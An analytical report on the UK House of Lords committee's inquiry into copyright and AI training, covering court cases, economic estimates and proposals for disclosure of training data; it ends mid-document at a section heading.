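CREATe, a University of Glasgow research centre on the regulation of the creative economy, proposed a smaller change to the law than a general exception. It thought section 29A was so narrow that it made research and development in the UK "risky", and wanted the section to cover all research and development before a product reaches the market. At that point, developers would have to disclose what they had used and obtain licences.

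Google and Microsoft also disliked the present boundary between commercial and non-commercial work. They said that advanced AI often comes out of collaboration between universities, public bodies and companies, and that the partners often intend to sell the result, so it is increasingly hard to say which work is non-commercial. For example, a university team may train a model for a research paper, and a company may ask to use it a year later.

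The News Media Association replied that this obstacle was a "feature, not a bug", because the limits on sharing datasets prevent collections made for research from being used for commercial training. It also objected that CREATe's scheme would let a company train its model before having to negotiate with anyone, "the very stage when rightsholders' leverage matters most". It added that "market entry" was undefined and that rightsholders would struggle to monitor it.

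The argument about leverage is strong. A newspaper can refuse to let a developer use its archive before training, but afterwards the developer already has the benefit of it. The Association of Photographers told the committee that machines "cannot yet unlearn", so withdrawing the archive from a finished model might mean training a new one. CREATe's proposal would only postpone payment, but owners would have to negotiate after losing most of their power to refuse. The committee was not persuaded that the change was necessary or desirable.

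### What developers' requests reveal

In paragraphs 36 and 37 the committee reasoned that technology companies would not have consistently lobbied for a broad commercial exception if they thought the existing exceptions clearly covered large-scale training. It concluded that the companies were mainly uncertain whether their practices would survive a challenge in court. It wrote that they wanted to reduce that risk "by weakening the current level of copyright protection", and that this was not a neutral attempt to clarify the law. Bosher had made the same argument about ministers, saying they would not have considered a new exception if an old one already applied.

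Developers probably do not regard their position as secure, since a company that is sure of a right seldom lobbies for it. But a company can doubt how a court will rule without believing that it is breaking the law. A developer that put its chance of winning at 80% would still want a statute that raised the figure to 100%, especially before spending a large sum on training a model. No UK court has ruled on training, so any careful company would want reassurance, whatever the law turns out to be.

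The same reasoning would imply that rightsholders, too, doubted that existing law gave them what they wanted. They called the law absolutely clear, yet they supported Baroness Kidron's amendments, which would have reinforced its application to AI, and most creative industry respondents to the government's consultation preferred requiring licences in all cases to leaving the law unchanged. Rightsholders had other reasons to seek changes, such as reaching models trained abroad and avoiding the cost of a test case, but developers can also say that they want to avoid that cost.

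The committee's claim that a new exception would weaken copyright is harder to defend. An exception would take something away from owners if the CDPA already forbids unlicensed commercial training, but otherwise it could just confirm what developers may do now. Paragraph 36 leaves the interpretation of the law to the courts, yet paragraph 37 is written as if they had already decided in the rightsholders' favour.

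Sinclair's answer to Viscount Colville was better evidence for the committee's view than the lobbying, because the argument it supports does not depend on anyone's motives. He conceded that developers make copies. The CDPA treats electronic storage as copying, and its section 29A exception covers only non-commercial research. A valuable training dataset is also difficult to describe as transient or as having no independent economic significance, as the section 28A exception would require.

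The committee wrote in paragraph 38 that making and processing digital copies on a large scale for training "may therefore be characterised as reproduction", even if the model keeps no readable copy and produces new work. It refused to describe the process as learning. In paragraph 39 it asked the government to rule out any reform of the CDPA that would remove the incentive to license works for training. The committee's legal opinion is not binding, and a judge could disagree.

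### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images' British lawsuit against Stability AI might have settled the question but did not. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. It originally complained about the use of its photographs in training and about the model's images, some of which bore Getty's watermarks.

Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that anyone had trained or developed the model in the UK, the only place where the CDPA restricts copying. Getty also dropped its copyright claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts on which that claim was based, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its claim under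 database right, a separate right that protects collections of data, because it depended on the other claims.

This left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns importing or dealing in infringing goods rather than making them. Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model into the UK, or possessed or dealt in it there; that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy"; and that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in the UK (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026).

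Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim on 4 November 2025, the day of the committee's first session. She found that Stable Diffusion does not store Getty's photographs, and that its weights "are not themselves an infringing copy". In her view, the weights were only the product of patterns the model had learned in training. She did find trade mark infringement.

Her judgment does not establish that training on copyright works is lawful. According to the National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, in December she had the court's order record that Getty had fought the abandoned claims "all the way to closing submissions", so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. Tobitt (2025) reported that she also gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software.

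The law firm Mills & Reeve expected the appeal to depend on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and on whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contains no copies of Getty's works. Getty says an infringing copy need not be an actual copy. It took its case to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

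If Getty wins, training a model abroad will no longer fully protect a developer, because bringing the finished model into the UK could infringe copyright. But the ruling might cover only models that people download. The weights for the web version of Stable Diffusion stay on servers outside the UK, so Taylor Wessing (2026) presumes that this version would not infringe and that Stability would have a way round the ruling. The newspaper in the flood example would gain little from a Getty victory if the chatbot trained on its article ran entirely on American servers.

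If Getty loses, a developer can avoid both kinds of claim by training abroad, provided that its model does not store copies. Mills & Reeve observed that this could discourage companies from training in the UK, which is the opposite of what the government wants. Technology companies cite that incentive to argue for an exception, while rightsholders cite it to argue for rules on models sold in Britain, wherever they were trained.

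### The Munich rulings

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court took a different view of what a model contains, in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. It held that both the lyrics memorised in the weights and those in the outputs were infringing copies. The case was brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, and OpenAI's appeal was still pending when the committee reported in March 2026. Rosati told the committee to pay attention to the case, but thought UK law could already deal with a model that regurgitates its training data.

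The Munich court went further in a later case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published in September, the court found infringement in Suno's training in the United States, memorisation by the model in Germany, the offering of the model to the public, and its outputs. The case concerned six sample compositions. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original but still counts as a copy.

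The Munich judges were also willing to rule on training done abroad. They held that German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany, and then spent 30 pages on whether American fair use protected Suno. They found that Suno did not have lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed YouTube's restrictions on downloading. In London, by contrast, Getty could not get a judgment even on its own training claim.

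These decisions do not bind British courts. They also concern different models and different works, so they conflict with the Getty judgment less than they seem to. A model may memorise a famous lyric that appears on thousands of websites and retain nothing recognisable of an ordinary stock photograph. But if the Court of Appeal accepts the comparison between a model and a compressed file, a claimant who can show memorisation will have a much better case than Getty had at trial.

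The EU's highest court has yet to decide *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a case referred by a Hungarian court. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that by November 2026 an adviser to the court had suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini system gives answers that infringe copyright.

### Why rightsholders seldom sue

Even if the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee is right about the law, a rightsholder has to find an infringement, prove it and pay for the case. Paragraphs 46 to 52 of the committee's report describe how hard this is.

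The first difficulty is proving that a work was copied, because its owner has no practical way to check what a developer has used. Researchers have shown that some models can reproduce long passages of copyrighted text, including nearly complete books. However, Ed Newton-Rex, the head of Fairly Trained, said that testing a model for signs of a particular work "takes time and does not always work". Google and Microsoft also said they design newer systems to avoid reciting their training data. A developer that succeeds will infringe less often through its outputs but will also remove some of the evidence of what it copied.

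Looking for copies among the outputs is almost as hard. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers cited an estimate of 34 million new synthetic images a day. The association's members have about 440,000 images each in their archives, on average. She compared finding a commercially important infringement to finding a needle in a haystack.

A claim can also fail because of where the copying happened. Getty's did, although Getty has far more money than a freelance photographer, and Trapova warned that British courts may sometimes have no jurisdiction. A duty to disclose training data would help claimants prove copying, but learning that it took place in Virginia would not give a newspaper a claim under the CDPA.

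The Copyright Licensing Agency said that enforcing copyright was already prohibitively expensive for many creators. The Society of Authors put the median author's income from book sales at £7,000. Doran said photographers also feared that losing in court could entrench infringement on a large scale.

The rules on damages make this worse. British courts generally award either compensation for the owner's loss or the infringer's profits, and can add more in cases such as flagrant infringement. The United States also has fixed sums per work, which an owner can receive without proving a loss. In Britain, an author would have to show what a licence for her book was worth, or how much of a developer's profit came from it. The developers' argument that no single work matters much could help them here, because if it is right, each owner has lost little. The American settlement in *Bartz v Anthropic*,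 by contrast, came to roughly $3,000 a book.

### Payment for past use

Many creators want money for works that companies have already used, as well as rules for the future. In a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, 92% of the members who responded wanted compensation for any past use of their work in training. In 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a financial settlement for past infringements "inevitable".

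The Lords committee also noted proposals that would not require each copyright owner to prove a claim. Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, has suggested a levy on companies that provide generative AI commercially. He would charge it on output rather than training, because the output competes with human work. Other proposals would give creators or the public a dividend from the value that AI produces. Either approach could pay a photographer who will never know which models were trained on her pictures, but somebody would have to decide how to divide the money.

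The committee recommended none of these schemes for past use. It concluded in paragraph 57 that the courts "may be the only viable means" of recovering damages for such use, although it had just said that detecting and proving infringement in AI output was often prohibitively difficult for rightsholders. A large picture agency or record label might still bring a case. Most of the authors and photographers whose representatives gave evidence could not, and would depend on someone else's lawsuit ending in a settlement that included them.

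## The economic case: losses to creators against investment in AI

Parliament could legalise unlicensed training whatever the courts decide about existing law, so the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also needed an economic argument against a new copyright exception. In the summary of its report, the committee described sacrificing the UK's creative capacity "for speculative AI gains" as "a poor bet".

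The creative industries contributed £124 billion in gross value added (GVA, the value of what a sector produces minus what it uses up in producing it) in 2023. They employed 2.4 million people, and the government expects their GVA to reach £141 billion in 2030. The AI sector contributed £11.8 billion in 2024 and employed about 86,000 people. The committee said that creators were already losing work to generative AI, and that a copyright exception would add to the harm by removing developers' reason to buy licences. It saw little evidence that weaker copyright would make the AI sector much bigger. Baroness Keeley accepted that AI might help the economy grow in future, but said that "the UK creative industries create jobs and economic value now", as quoted in the British Copyright Council's *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report*.

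A copyright exception would be a bad deal only if it cost the creative industries more than it brought in elsewhere. Judging that requires evidence about the effects of this one change in British law, but much of the committee's evidence concerned broader issues, such as how generative AI affects creators around the world.

### Forecast losses

The largest figure in the committee's evidence is a forecast that music and audiovisual creators worldwide will lose €22 billion by 2028. It comes from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which the consultancy PMP Strategy carried out for CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) divides the five-year total into €10 billion in music and €12 billion in audiovisual work. In 2028, 24% of music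 creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk. Translators who write dubbing and subtitles would have the largest share of revenue at risk, at 56%, compared with 15 to 20% for screenwriters and directors.

For music, PMP Strategy projected the royalties that collecting societies gather to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist. It then estimated how much of each kind of income AI would take, for example up to 30% of digital royalties and about 22% of royalties from television and radio. It based these rates on interviews and workshops with about 50 people, who were from collecting societies or were other industry experts. The 24% is therefore an average of informed guesses rather than an extension of an observed decline, and some of the guesses came from organisations whose job is to protect creators' royalties.

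This study also measures losses against an imagined world without AI, so a loss does not necessarily mean that creators will earn less than they do now. PMP Strategy expected the consumer streaming market to grow from €36 billion in 2023 to €57 billion in 2028, and music creators' share of it to fall from 8.2% to 6.4%. On those figures, their streaming income would rise from about €3 billion to about €3.6 billion, roughly €0.9 billion less than it would have been without AI.

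The committee attributed the €22 billion to both "unlicensed content usage and market substitution", but the calculation covers only substitution, meaning AI songs that replace human ones and AI tools that reduce what film and television producers spend on people. It does not include the value of work used for training without payment. A company that had licensed every song in its training data could still sell shops cheap background music and put composers out of work. The forecast also assumes that the law stays as it is. The €22 billion therefore does not measure the cost of a copyright exception, and refusing an exception would not prevent the loss.

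### Losses that creators report

The committee's British evidence of harm came mainly from creators' organisations surveying their own members. In the session published by UK Parliament, Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers said that more than 58% of the photographers in a February 2025 survey had lost work to generative AI, double the figure from five months earlier. The average loss was about £14,400 each. She gave a total of £43 million, which matches that average multiplied across all of the association's roughly 3,000 members.

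Doran also said that the surveyed members' average turnover had risen by 21% in two years, to about £105,000. The committee reported the 58% in paragraph 42 but did not mention this rise there. Both figures can be true, because a few busy studios can raise the average while many freelancers lose jobs, and turnover is not profit. But the rise makes it harder to say how much poorer AI had made photographers as a group.

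Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, reported that 86% of authors in surveys from 2024 and 2025 said AI had already reduced their ability to earn, and 57% no longer thought a creative career would be sustainable. More than a third of illustrators had lost commissions to AI, with losses of around £9,262 per creator. She said literary translators were increasingly asked to correct a machine's translation for less than they would earn by translating the book themselves.

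Ganley said that authors' incomes had fallen by 60% over 16 years. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so generative AI cannot explain the whole decline, and authors may not know how much of the latest fall in their earnings it caused. When presenting the survey results, neither Ganley nor Doran said how many members had responded. People who have lost work to AI also have more reason to answer a survey about it.

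Still, a translator who reports that she now receives machine-translated text to correct is describing her own experience. The surveys are good evidence that AI is displacing some paid work, but weak evidence of how much. They do not show how much of that displacement is due to training without a licence, which is the practice a copyright exception would allow.

For news publishers, the committee relied on research by the communications regulator Ofcom into what it called "Google Zero". For example, if a reader learns from Google's AI summary how high a river rose in a flood, she may not visit the website of the regional newspaper that sent a reporter there, and the newspaper loses the advertising income from her visit. This can happen even if the summary is accurate, names the newspaper and copies none of the reporter's wording.

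### Counting AI music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has used software since January 2025 to detect tracks made entirely by AI. Tom Kiehl of UK Music and the committee both cited its figures as evidence that AI music was flooding the market. Deezer's count of these tracks has risen further since the committee reported.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks received per day | Share of daily uploads |
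|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | Over 28% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | About 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% at peak |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

The number of fully AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer tripled between its reports *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and then levelled off. Deezer sells its detection technology, which gives it a reason to publicise the problem, but these figures are counts of files, not forecasts.

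Streaming services generally divide a pool of royalties according to the number of plays, so an AI track costs human musicians little unless it is played. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Typically, a fraudster uploads tracks and uses software to play them and collect the royalties. Deezer excludes such streams from payment when it detects them. If the 85% rate still holds, plays of AI tracks by real people make up 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

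This is far from PMP Strategy's forecast that AI music would bring in about 20% of traditional streaming platforms' revenue in 2028. But Deezer is not a typical platform, because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) attributes the low share of listening to the company's own measures. A service that recommended AI music to people who want quiet music for work might have a much higher share.

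Some evidence suggests that listeners outside Deezer do come across AI-generated music. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. Among the streaming users that Ipsos surveyed in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The 57% figure measures how widely AI music has spread, not how much income it has taken, because a track in a library could be a favourite or a song that its owner never played again.

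### What creative firms gain from AI

Creative businesses also use AI, as its critics on the committee's first panel acknowledged. Kiehl said it could help musicians in their creative work and make music companies more efficient. The government pointed to "createch" firms, which combine creative work with advanced technology. Nearly 40% of them had adopted AI by September 2024, and the government expects them to generate £18 billion in GVA over the next decade.

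The government concluded that AI would "underpin growth" across the creative sectors, but the £18 billion is the total it expects createch firms to produce, including whatever they would have produced without AI. PMP Strategy tried to separate new revenue from replaced revenue in consumer music streaming. It expected AI to add €1.4 billion to the market in 2028, while about €10 billion of AI music revenue would replace revenue from human work.

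Createch firms and musicians can use AI without a British copyright exception. A producer in Manchester, for example, can clean up a recording with software trained in the United States. Licensing income is the only benefit of AI to creators that clearly depends on copyright law. Several witnesses hoped it would become a new source of revenue, but an exception would reduce it.

### The investment estimate

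Technology companies argued that copyright was holding back investment in British AI. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition called the existing law a "ceiling to our ambition", and said that public money and cheaper energy would not be enough if start-ups could not get data. Antony Walker of techUK, when asked, said copyright was "of pretty equal relevance" to obstacles such as energy prices and access to capital.

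Meta supported the argument with Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which the CCIA, Matthew Sinclair's trade body, commissioned. By the committee's account, the study's estimate of AI investment in the UK in 2025 was $6.4 billion with an exception and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. The implied gain is $3.2 billion to $4.5 billion.

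That subtraction is wrong because the $6.4 billion is all AI investment in the UK, while the lower figures include only investment that Europe Economics considered sensitive to the law on mining. With an exception, the sensitive part would be $4.3 billion. The study therefore estimates the gain at $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion (£0.8 billion to £1.8 billion), and total AI investment without an exception would be $4 billion to $5.3 billion. In paragraph 32 the committee mistakenly made the case for an exception look stronger than the CCIA's consultants had.

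Europe Economics reached its estimate in three steps:

1. It took a forecast of $320 billion in worldwide AI investment in 2025 and gave the UK its usual share of 2%, which is $6.4 billion.
2. It used a survey by the polling company JL Partners of 500 developers, investors and others working in British AI. On average they thought that 67.5% of the tasks in AI investment relied on public data that copyright might protect, so the study treated 67.5% of the money, $4.3 billion, as sensitive.
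3. The same sum for 2024 came to $3.2 billion. The study assumed that without an exception sensitive investment would either stay at that level or fall by 40%, to $1.9 billion, because respondents expected only about 60% of tasks to remain in the UK.

The weak point is the study's growth assumption that the UK can keep its 2% share of the world's AI investment only by introducing a commercial exception, even though it won that share without one. Europe Economics suggested that some investors had come because they expected the government to change the law eventually, and that a formal refusal would drive them away. This is plausible, since ministers had proposed an exception in 2022 and again in 2024. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought the sector would probably reconsider whether the country was competitive if UK rules did not match those of other countries.

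But the respondents worked in the industry that wanted the exception. The question behind the 40% fall also included the claim that, without the exception, developers would be "unable to train on publicly-available data without a risk" of breaching copyright, which encouraged a pessimistic answer. The survey has much the same weakness as the surveys of authors and photographers, but the committee judged it more harshly. It treated the creators' answers as evidence of "tangible harms" but found the evidence for investment unconvincing. One good reason to give the creators more weight is that many of them were reporting work they had already lost, while the AI respondents were predicting what companies would do.

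Europe Economics checked its result against two older studies of copyright and cloud computing. One had estimated that an American fair use ruling in 2008 increased venture capital investment by between $728 million and $1.3 billion over two and a half years. To convert this to a British figure for 2024, the consultants scaled it down for the size of the economy, then multiplied it by 8.2 for growth in venture capital and by five on the assumption that venture capital was a fifth of all investment. This gave $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion a year, close to their main estimate. The same method applied to restrictive rulings in France and Germany gave only $575 million, about half the bottom of their range. They described the method as rough and claimed only that their estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

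The study measures only investment. The committee pointed out that it does not subtract the licence fees creators would lose. Nor does it estimate how much the investment would add to GVA. It assumes an effective exception without examining any particular design. The gain in investment could have been smaller under the opt-out that ministers proposed in 2024, since developers would still have needed some licences.

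### Whether copyright drives companies abroad

The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre (Creative PEC), a research body, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there was "little evidence that copyright is the main reason" why AI companies put important operations outside the UK. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained observed that the largest technology companies were based elsewhere long before generative AI.

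The committee found support in the government's own work. In the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, businesses mentioned finance and talent as barriers to growth more often than unclear regulation, and the sector had grown without a commercial copyright exception. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan contained little about copyright, and ministers reported that they had met 38 of its 50 commitments within a year. In the committee's earlier inquiry into why British technology companies struggled to expand, witnesses asked for better access to data, mostly public datasets and specialised collections, but they considered money, computing power and skilled staff more pressing.

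This evidence makes it unlikely that copyright is the main constraint on British AI, but it does not show that copyright has no effect. The committee concluded in paragraph 58 that nobody had convincingly shown copyright to be "the primary constraint", but removing a lesser constraint could still be worthwhile. A survey of AI companies in the UK would also miss any company that had stayed away because of copyright. Many British AI companies probably build products on other companies' models, so they would have little reason to complain about the law on training. The few companies that might train a very large model in the UK could care about it a great deal.

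### Comparing the two sectors

In the same paragraph, the committee set the AI sector's "around £12 billion" beside the creative industries' £124 billion. These figures show the size of each sector, but the committee had no estimate of how much an exception would expand or shrink either one. The creative industries are about 10.5 times the size of the AI sector, so losing 1% of their output would cancel out a 10.5% expansion in AI. If an exception made the AI sector 10% larger and the creative industries 0.5% smaller, the country would gain about £1.2 billion and lose about £0.6 billion. If the creative industries shrank by 2% instead, the loss would be about £2.5 billion.

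The £124 billion also covers more than the authors, musicians, photographers and news publishers who appeared before the committee. The official definition of the creative industries includes IT, software and computer services, the largest subsector, which has made up roughly two-fifths of the total in recent years. Without it, the figure would be about £75 billion, still more than six times the AI sector's. Software companies own copyright too, and developers train models on code, but many software companies also build or use AI and might welcome a copyright exception. The official figures could count the same company in both sectors.

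The AI sector's output, however, excludes most of what the government hopes to gain from AI, because ministers expect the largest gains to come from businesses throughout the economy adopting it, as the committee acknowledged in paragraph 5. Public First's *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses*, which Microsoft commissioned, estimated that adoption could add £510 billion to the economy by 2035, and that the wrong rules could cost up to £220 billion of this. The estimates came from a model of four possible policies and a survey of 1,000 businesses.

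These sums are far larger than anything in the committee's comparison, but it is not clear that they depend on a copyright exception. A British bank can use a chatbot trained in California under current law. The link is clearer for companies that mine text themselves, such as a drug company searching thousands of journal articles for side effects. Option 1, which would require licences in all cases, would put adoption more at risk, since ministers feared it would keep some of the most capable models out of the UK.

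Foreign training also limits the harm from an exception. Models trained in the United States already compete with British illustrators and composers, and would continue to do so even if Parliament rejected any exception. With an exception, creators would most directly lose the prospect of charging for training in the UK, along with some of their bargaining power over developers. The country would gain whatever training and related investment moved to the UK as a result. Both amounts are likely to be much smaller than the sector totals, and the committee had no reliable figure for either.

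The committee's case is stronger as an argument about the burden of proof. In paragraph 59 it said that creators were already being harmed and that the benefits of reform were unproven, so the case for an exception had not been made. Caution also makes sense because repealing an exception would not remove the influence of creators' work from existing models. Europe Economics argued that waiting does lasting harm too, because new investment tends to go where earlier investment went. The committee looked to the government's forthcoming economic assessment for better evidence. Twelve days later, the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* described the economic effect of existing law on text and data mining as "uncertain", but acknowledged that the law might be limiting growth.

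## Disclosure of training data

UK law does not require AI developers to publish what they trained their models on. Some developers use datasets that anyone can inspect, while others disclose little or nothing. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called greater transparency "the key battleground" in building a licensing-first system, and discussed it in paragraphs 85 to 127 of its report.

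A developer that can copy a work without the owner finding out has little reason to pay for it. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained told the committee that requiring disclosure was "the single most important and impactful thing" the government could do to support licensing. He knew of investors who had turned down companies that paid for training data because their competitors did not pay. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for visual artists, said that without information about how their work is used, owners cannot know what they are licensing or what it is worth.

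Secrecy also makes enforcement harder, as the EU case *Like Company v Google* shows. In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, recommended that the court decline to answer two questions about AI training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on the Hungarian publisher's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). If the court agrees, the publisher will get no ruling on training.

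Owen Meredith of the News Media Association pointed out that checks for personal data, bias and illegal images also depend on knowing what is in the training data. He therefore objected to offering creators disclosure in exchange for weaker copyright, which is roughly what ministers had proposed in 2024.

### What the committee recommended

The committee did not expect voluntary codes to be enough. Eleonora Rosati had told it that "a voluntary obligation is no obligation". In paragraphs 114 to 118 it asked the government to:

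- Put large AI developers under a statutory duty to report on their training data, in more detail than EU law requires.
- Choose a regulator to set standard formats for the reports, monitor compliance and take enforcement action.
- Avoid disproportionate burdens on smaller UK firms, for example by tailoring the requirements.
- Explore making commercial developers give the regulator more detailed information in confidence.

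The committee did not say which regulator it had in mind. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had told it that the communications regulator, Ofcom, might not have the resources. A 2023 review by Lord Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had suggested that the Intellectual Property Office should coordinate intelligence on copyright infringement by AI.

The committee did not define a large developer or decide how detailed the public reports should be. It wanted the government to bring AI firms and rightsholders together to work out the details. Similar talks on a code of practice had failed by 2024, but developers did not face a statutory duty then. Ministers told the committee that they accepted a role in setting disclosure requirements, and they have since promised to review developers' practice.

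### One photograph, three kinds of disclosure

Rightsholders told the committee that disclosure must be "granular", meaning detailed enough to identify individual works. Suppose a freelance photographer put a picture on her own small website, and a developer's crawler copied it to train an image generator. The kind of disclosure the law required would determine what she could find out.

#### An EU-style summary

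The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content using a six-page official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three sections: general information about the developer and the model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the developer dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Pinsent Masons explains that the developer must also list the websites from which it took the most data.

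The photographer would learn from a properly completed summary that the model had trained on images. She would also learn which crawlers had collected data and which large public datasets the developer had used. Her own website would probably be too small to be listed. The summary would give only a rough idea of the amount of material, because the template accepts "broad, approximate ranges". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this compromise. She would know that the developer might have copied her picture. To find out whether it had, she would have to search any public datasets the summary identified, and she would get an answer only if the picture was in one of them.

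#### The ten-point model

DACS and PICSEL, another collective management organisation for visual artists, developed a more demanding model with the think tank Convocation Research and Design Labs. Developers would publish:

1. The sources and owners of each dataset, with web addresses for public online sources.
2. Information about individual works, such as image size, metadata and labels.
3. The period in which they collected the data.
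4. The location of the dataset.
5. The legal basis for taking in and processing each dataset.
6. The share that each source contributed to training or fine-tuning.
7. The region where training took place.
8. The steps they took to comply with UK copyright law, including any opt-outs.
9. Any third parties that supplied data.
10. The types of automated tool, such as crawlers, that collected it.

The photographer could search this information for her web address or for the metadata in her file. If she found the picture, she could also learn roughly when the developer had collected it and on what legal basis. She would learn from point 7 whether she had a claim in the UK, the issue on which Getty's training claim failed. She might still miss the picture if the crawler had found it on somebody else's website with her name removed.

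#### A confidential query

In paragraph 106, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee suggested that developers could give a regulator detailed records of their training data, and rightsholders could then ask the regulator about their own work. A photographer, for example, would get an answer about her picture without seeing the rest of the dataset. Both Secretaries of State said they were willing to consider the idea.

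The committee based its disclosure proposal on the "model documentation form" in the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, but that form would not be detailed enough. It covers the training method, the types of data, the number of data points, and whether the data came from crawling, public datasets or licences. A regulator with only this information could not tell a photographer whether a particular picture was used in training. The regulator also has to keep the form's contents confidential. A British scheme would need a searchable record of individual works, and the regulator would need the power to tell owners about matches.

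### The presumption of use

The British Copyright Council proposed requiring each developer to publish a "transparency usage report" that would let rightsholders identify the works it used. If a developer failed to publish one, a court would presume that it had used the claimant's work unless the developer could prove otherwise.

Normally the photographer would have to prove that the developer copied her picture. Under this proposal, she would have to show that she owned the picture and that the developer had not published a report. The developer would then have to show that the picture was not in its data, which it could do by searching good records but would find almost impossible without any. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep records and publish reports, even without pressure from a regulator. CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, had also recommended looking at duties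 that private parties could enforce.

The presumption would not remove other barriers to suing, such as copying done abroad, legal costs and the difficulty of valuing the photographer's loss. A developer might also avoid the presumption by publishing a vague report, unless the law set a minimum standard. The Council also wanted a regulator and clear consequences for breaches, such as fines or market restrictions. The committee described the presumption in paragraph 95 but did not recommend it.

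### Developers' objections

Google's Roxanne Carter said that a list of every web address would be "too vast, even for Google", and that publishing it would amount to summarising the internet. Newton-Rex replied that AI companies typically keep detailed records of their training data, so there would be "no extra process". Andres Guadamuz thought that keeping records of data sources was feasible but that disclosing every page would be technically demanding. Copyright owners would search the list by computer, so its length alone is not much of an obstacle. A developer would find it harder to say which pages remained after cleaning, or to describe the contents of a dataset it bought from someone else.

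Several technology witnesses also said that developers could not check who owned each work, because the UK has no register of copyright works and ownership information online is often poor. This would be a serious problem if the law required developers to name every owner, but much less of one if they only had to record what they copied and where they found it. A photographer, for example, could recognise her own picture from that record.

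OpenAI was worried about trade secrets. It told the committee that developers invest heavily in choosing and refining data, and that a list of individual works or web addresses would reveal the results to competitors. Guadamuz agreed that publishing a full list would be commercially sensitive. This objection is strongest against point 6 of the DACS and PICSEL model, since a competitor could copy a successful mixture of sources. A competitor would learn very little if a regulator told a photographer that a developer had used one of her pictures.

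Google warned that detailed disclosure could also help people attack a model. For instance, someone who knew which obscure websites a developer relied on could plant misleading material on them. Giving the information to a regulator in confidence would reduce this risk too, but attackers would then have a reason to steal the regulator's files.

Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition called the level of detail "impossible for startups to meet". techUK expected high compliance costs, but reported that a minority of its members thought a well-designed duty that fitted existing practice might not cost too much. In response, the committee proposed tailoring the requirements for smaller firms.

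Ali also asked what the point was if disclosure could not lead to payment for individual rightsholders. But an organisation such as DACS could use the records to negotiate for thousands of photographers together and to decide how to share out the money. Meta also saw little practical benefit in detailed disclosure, and techUK thought that very long disclosures could make it harder for small rightsholders to check for their work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this scepticism. It compared data disclosure to nutrition labels and found that current policies often fail to achieve their aims.

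OpenAI said that developers already provide "significant insights" in documents such as model cards, which describe a model's design and performance. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired training data and what was in it. Among the six companies it scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, OpenAI fell from second place to last place for overall transparency.

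Witnesses from the technology sector preferred general summaries. OpenAI favoured "aggregate, non-specific disclosures", and Google accepted that high-level summaries might be feasible. The EU has made summaries compulsory, so its experience shows how much rightsholders can learn from them in practice.

### The EU's rules in practice

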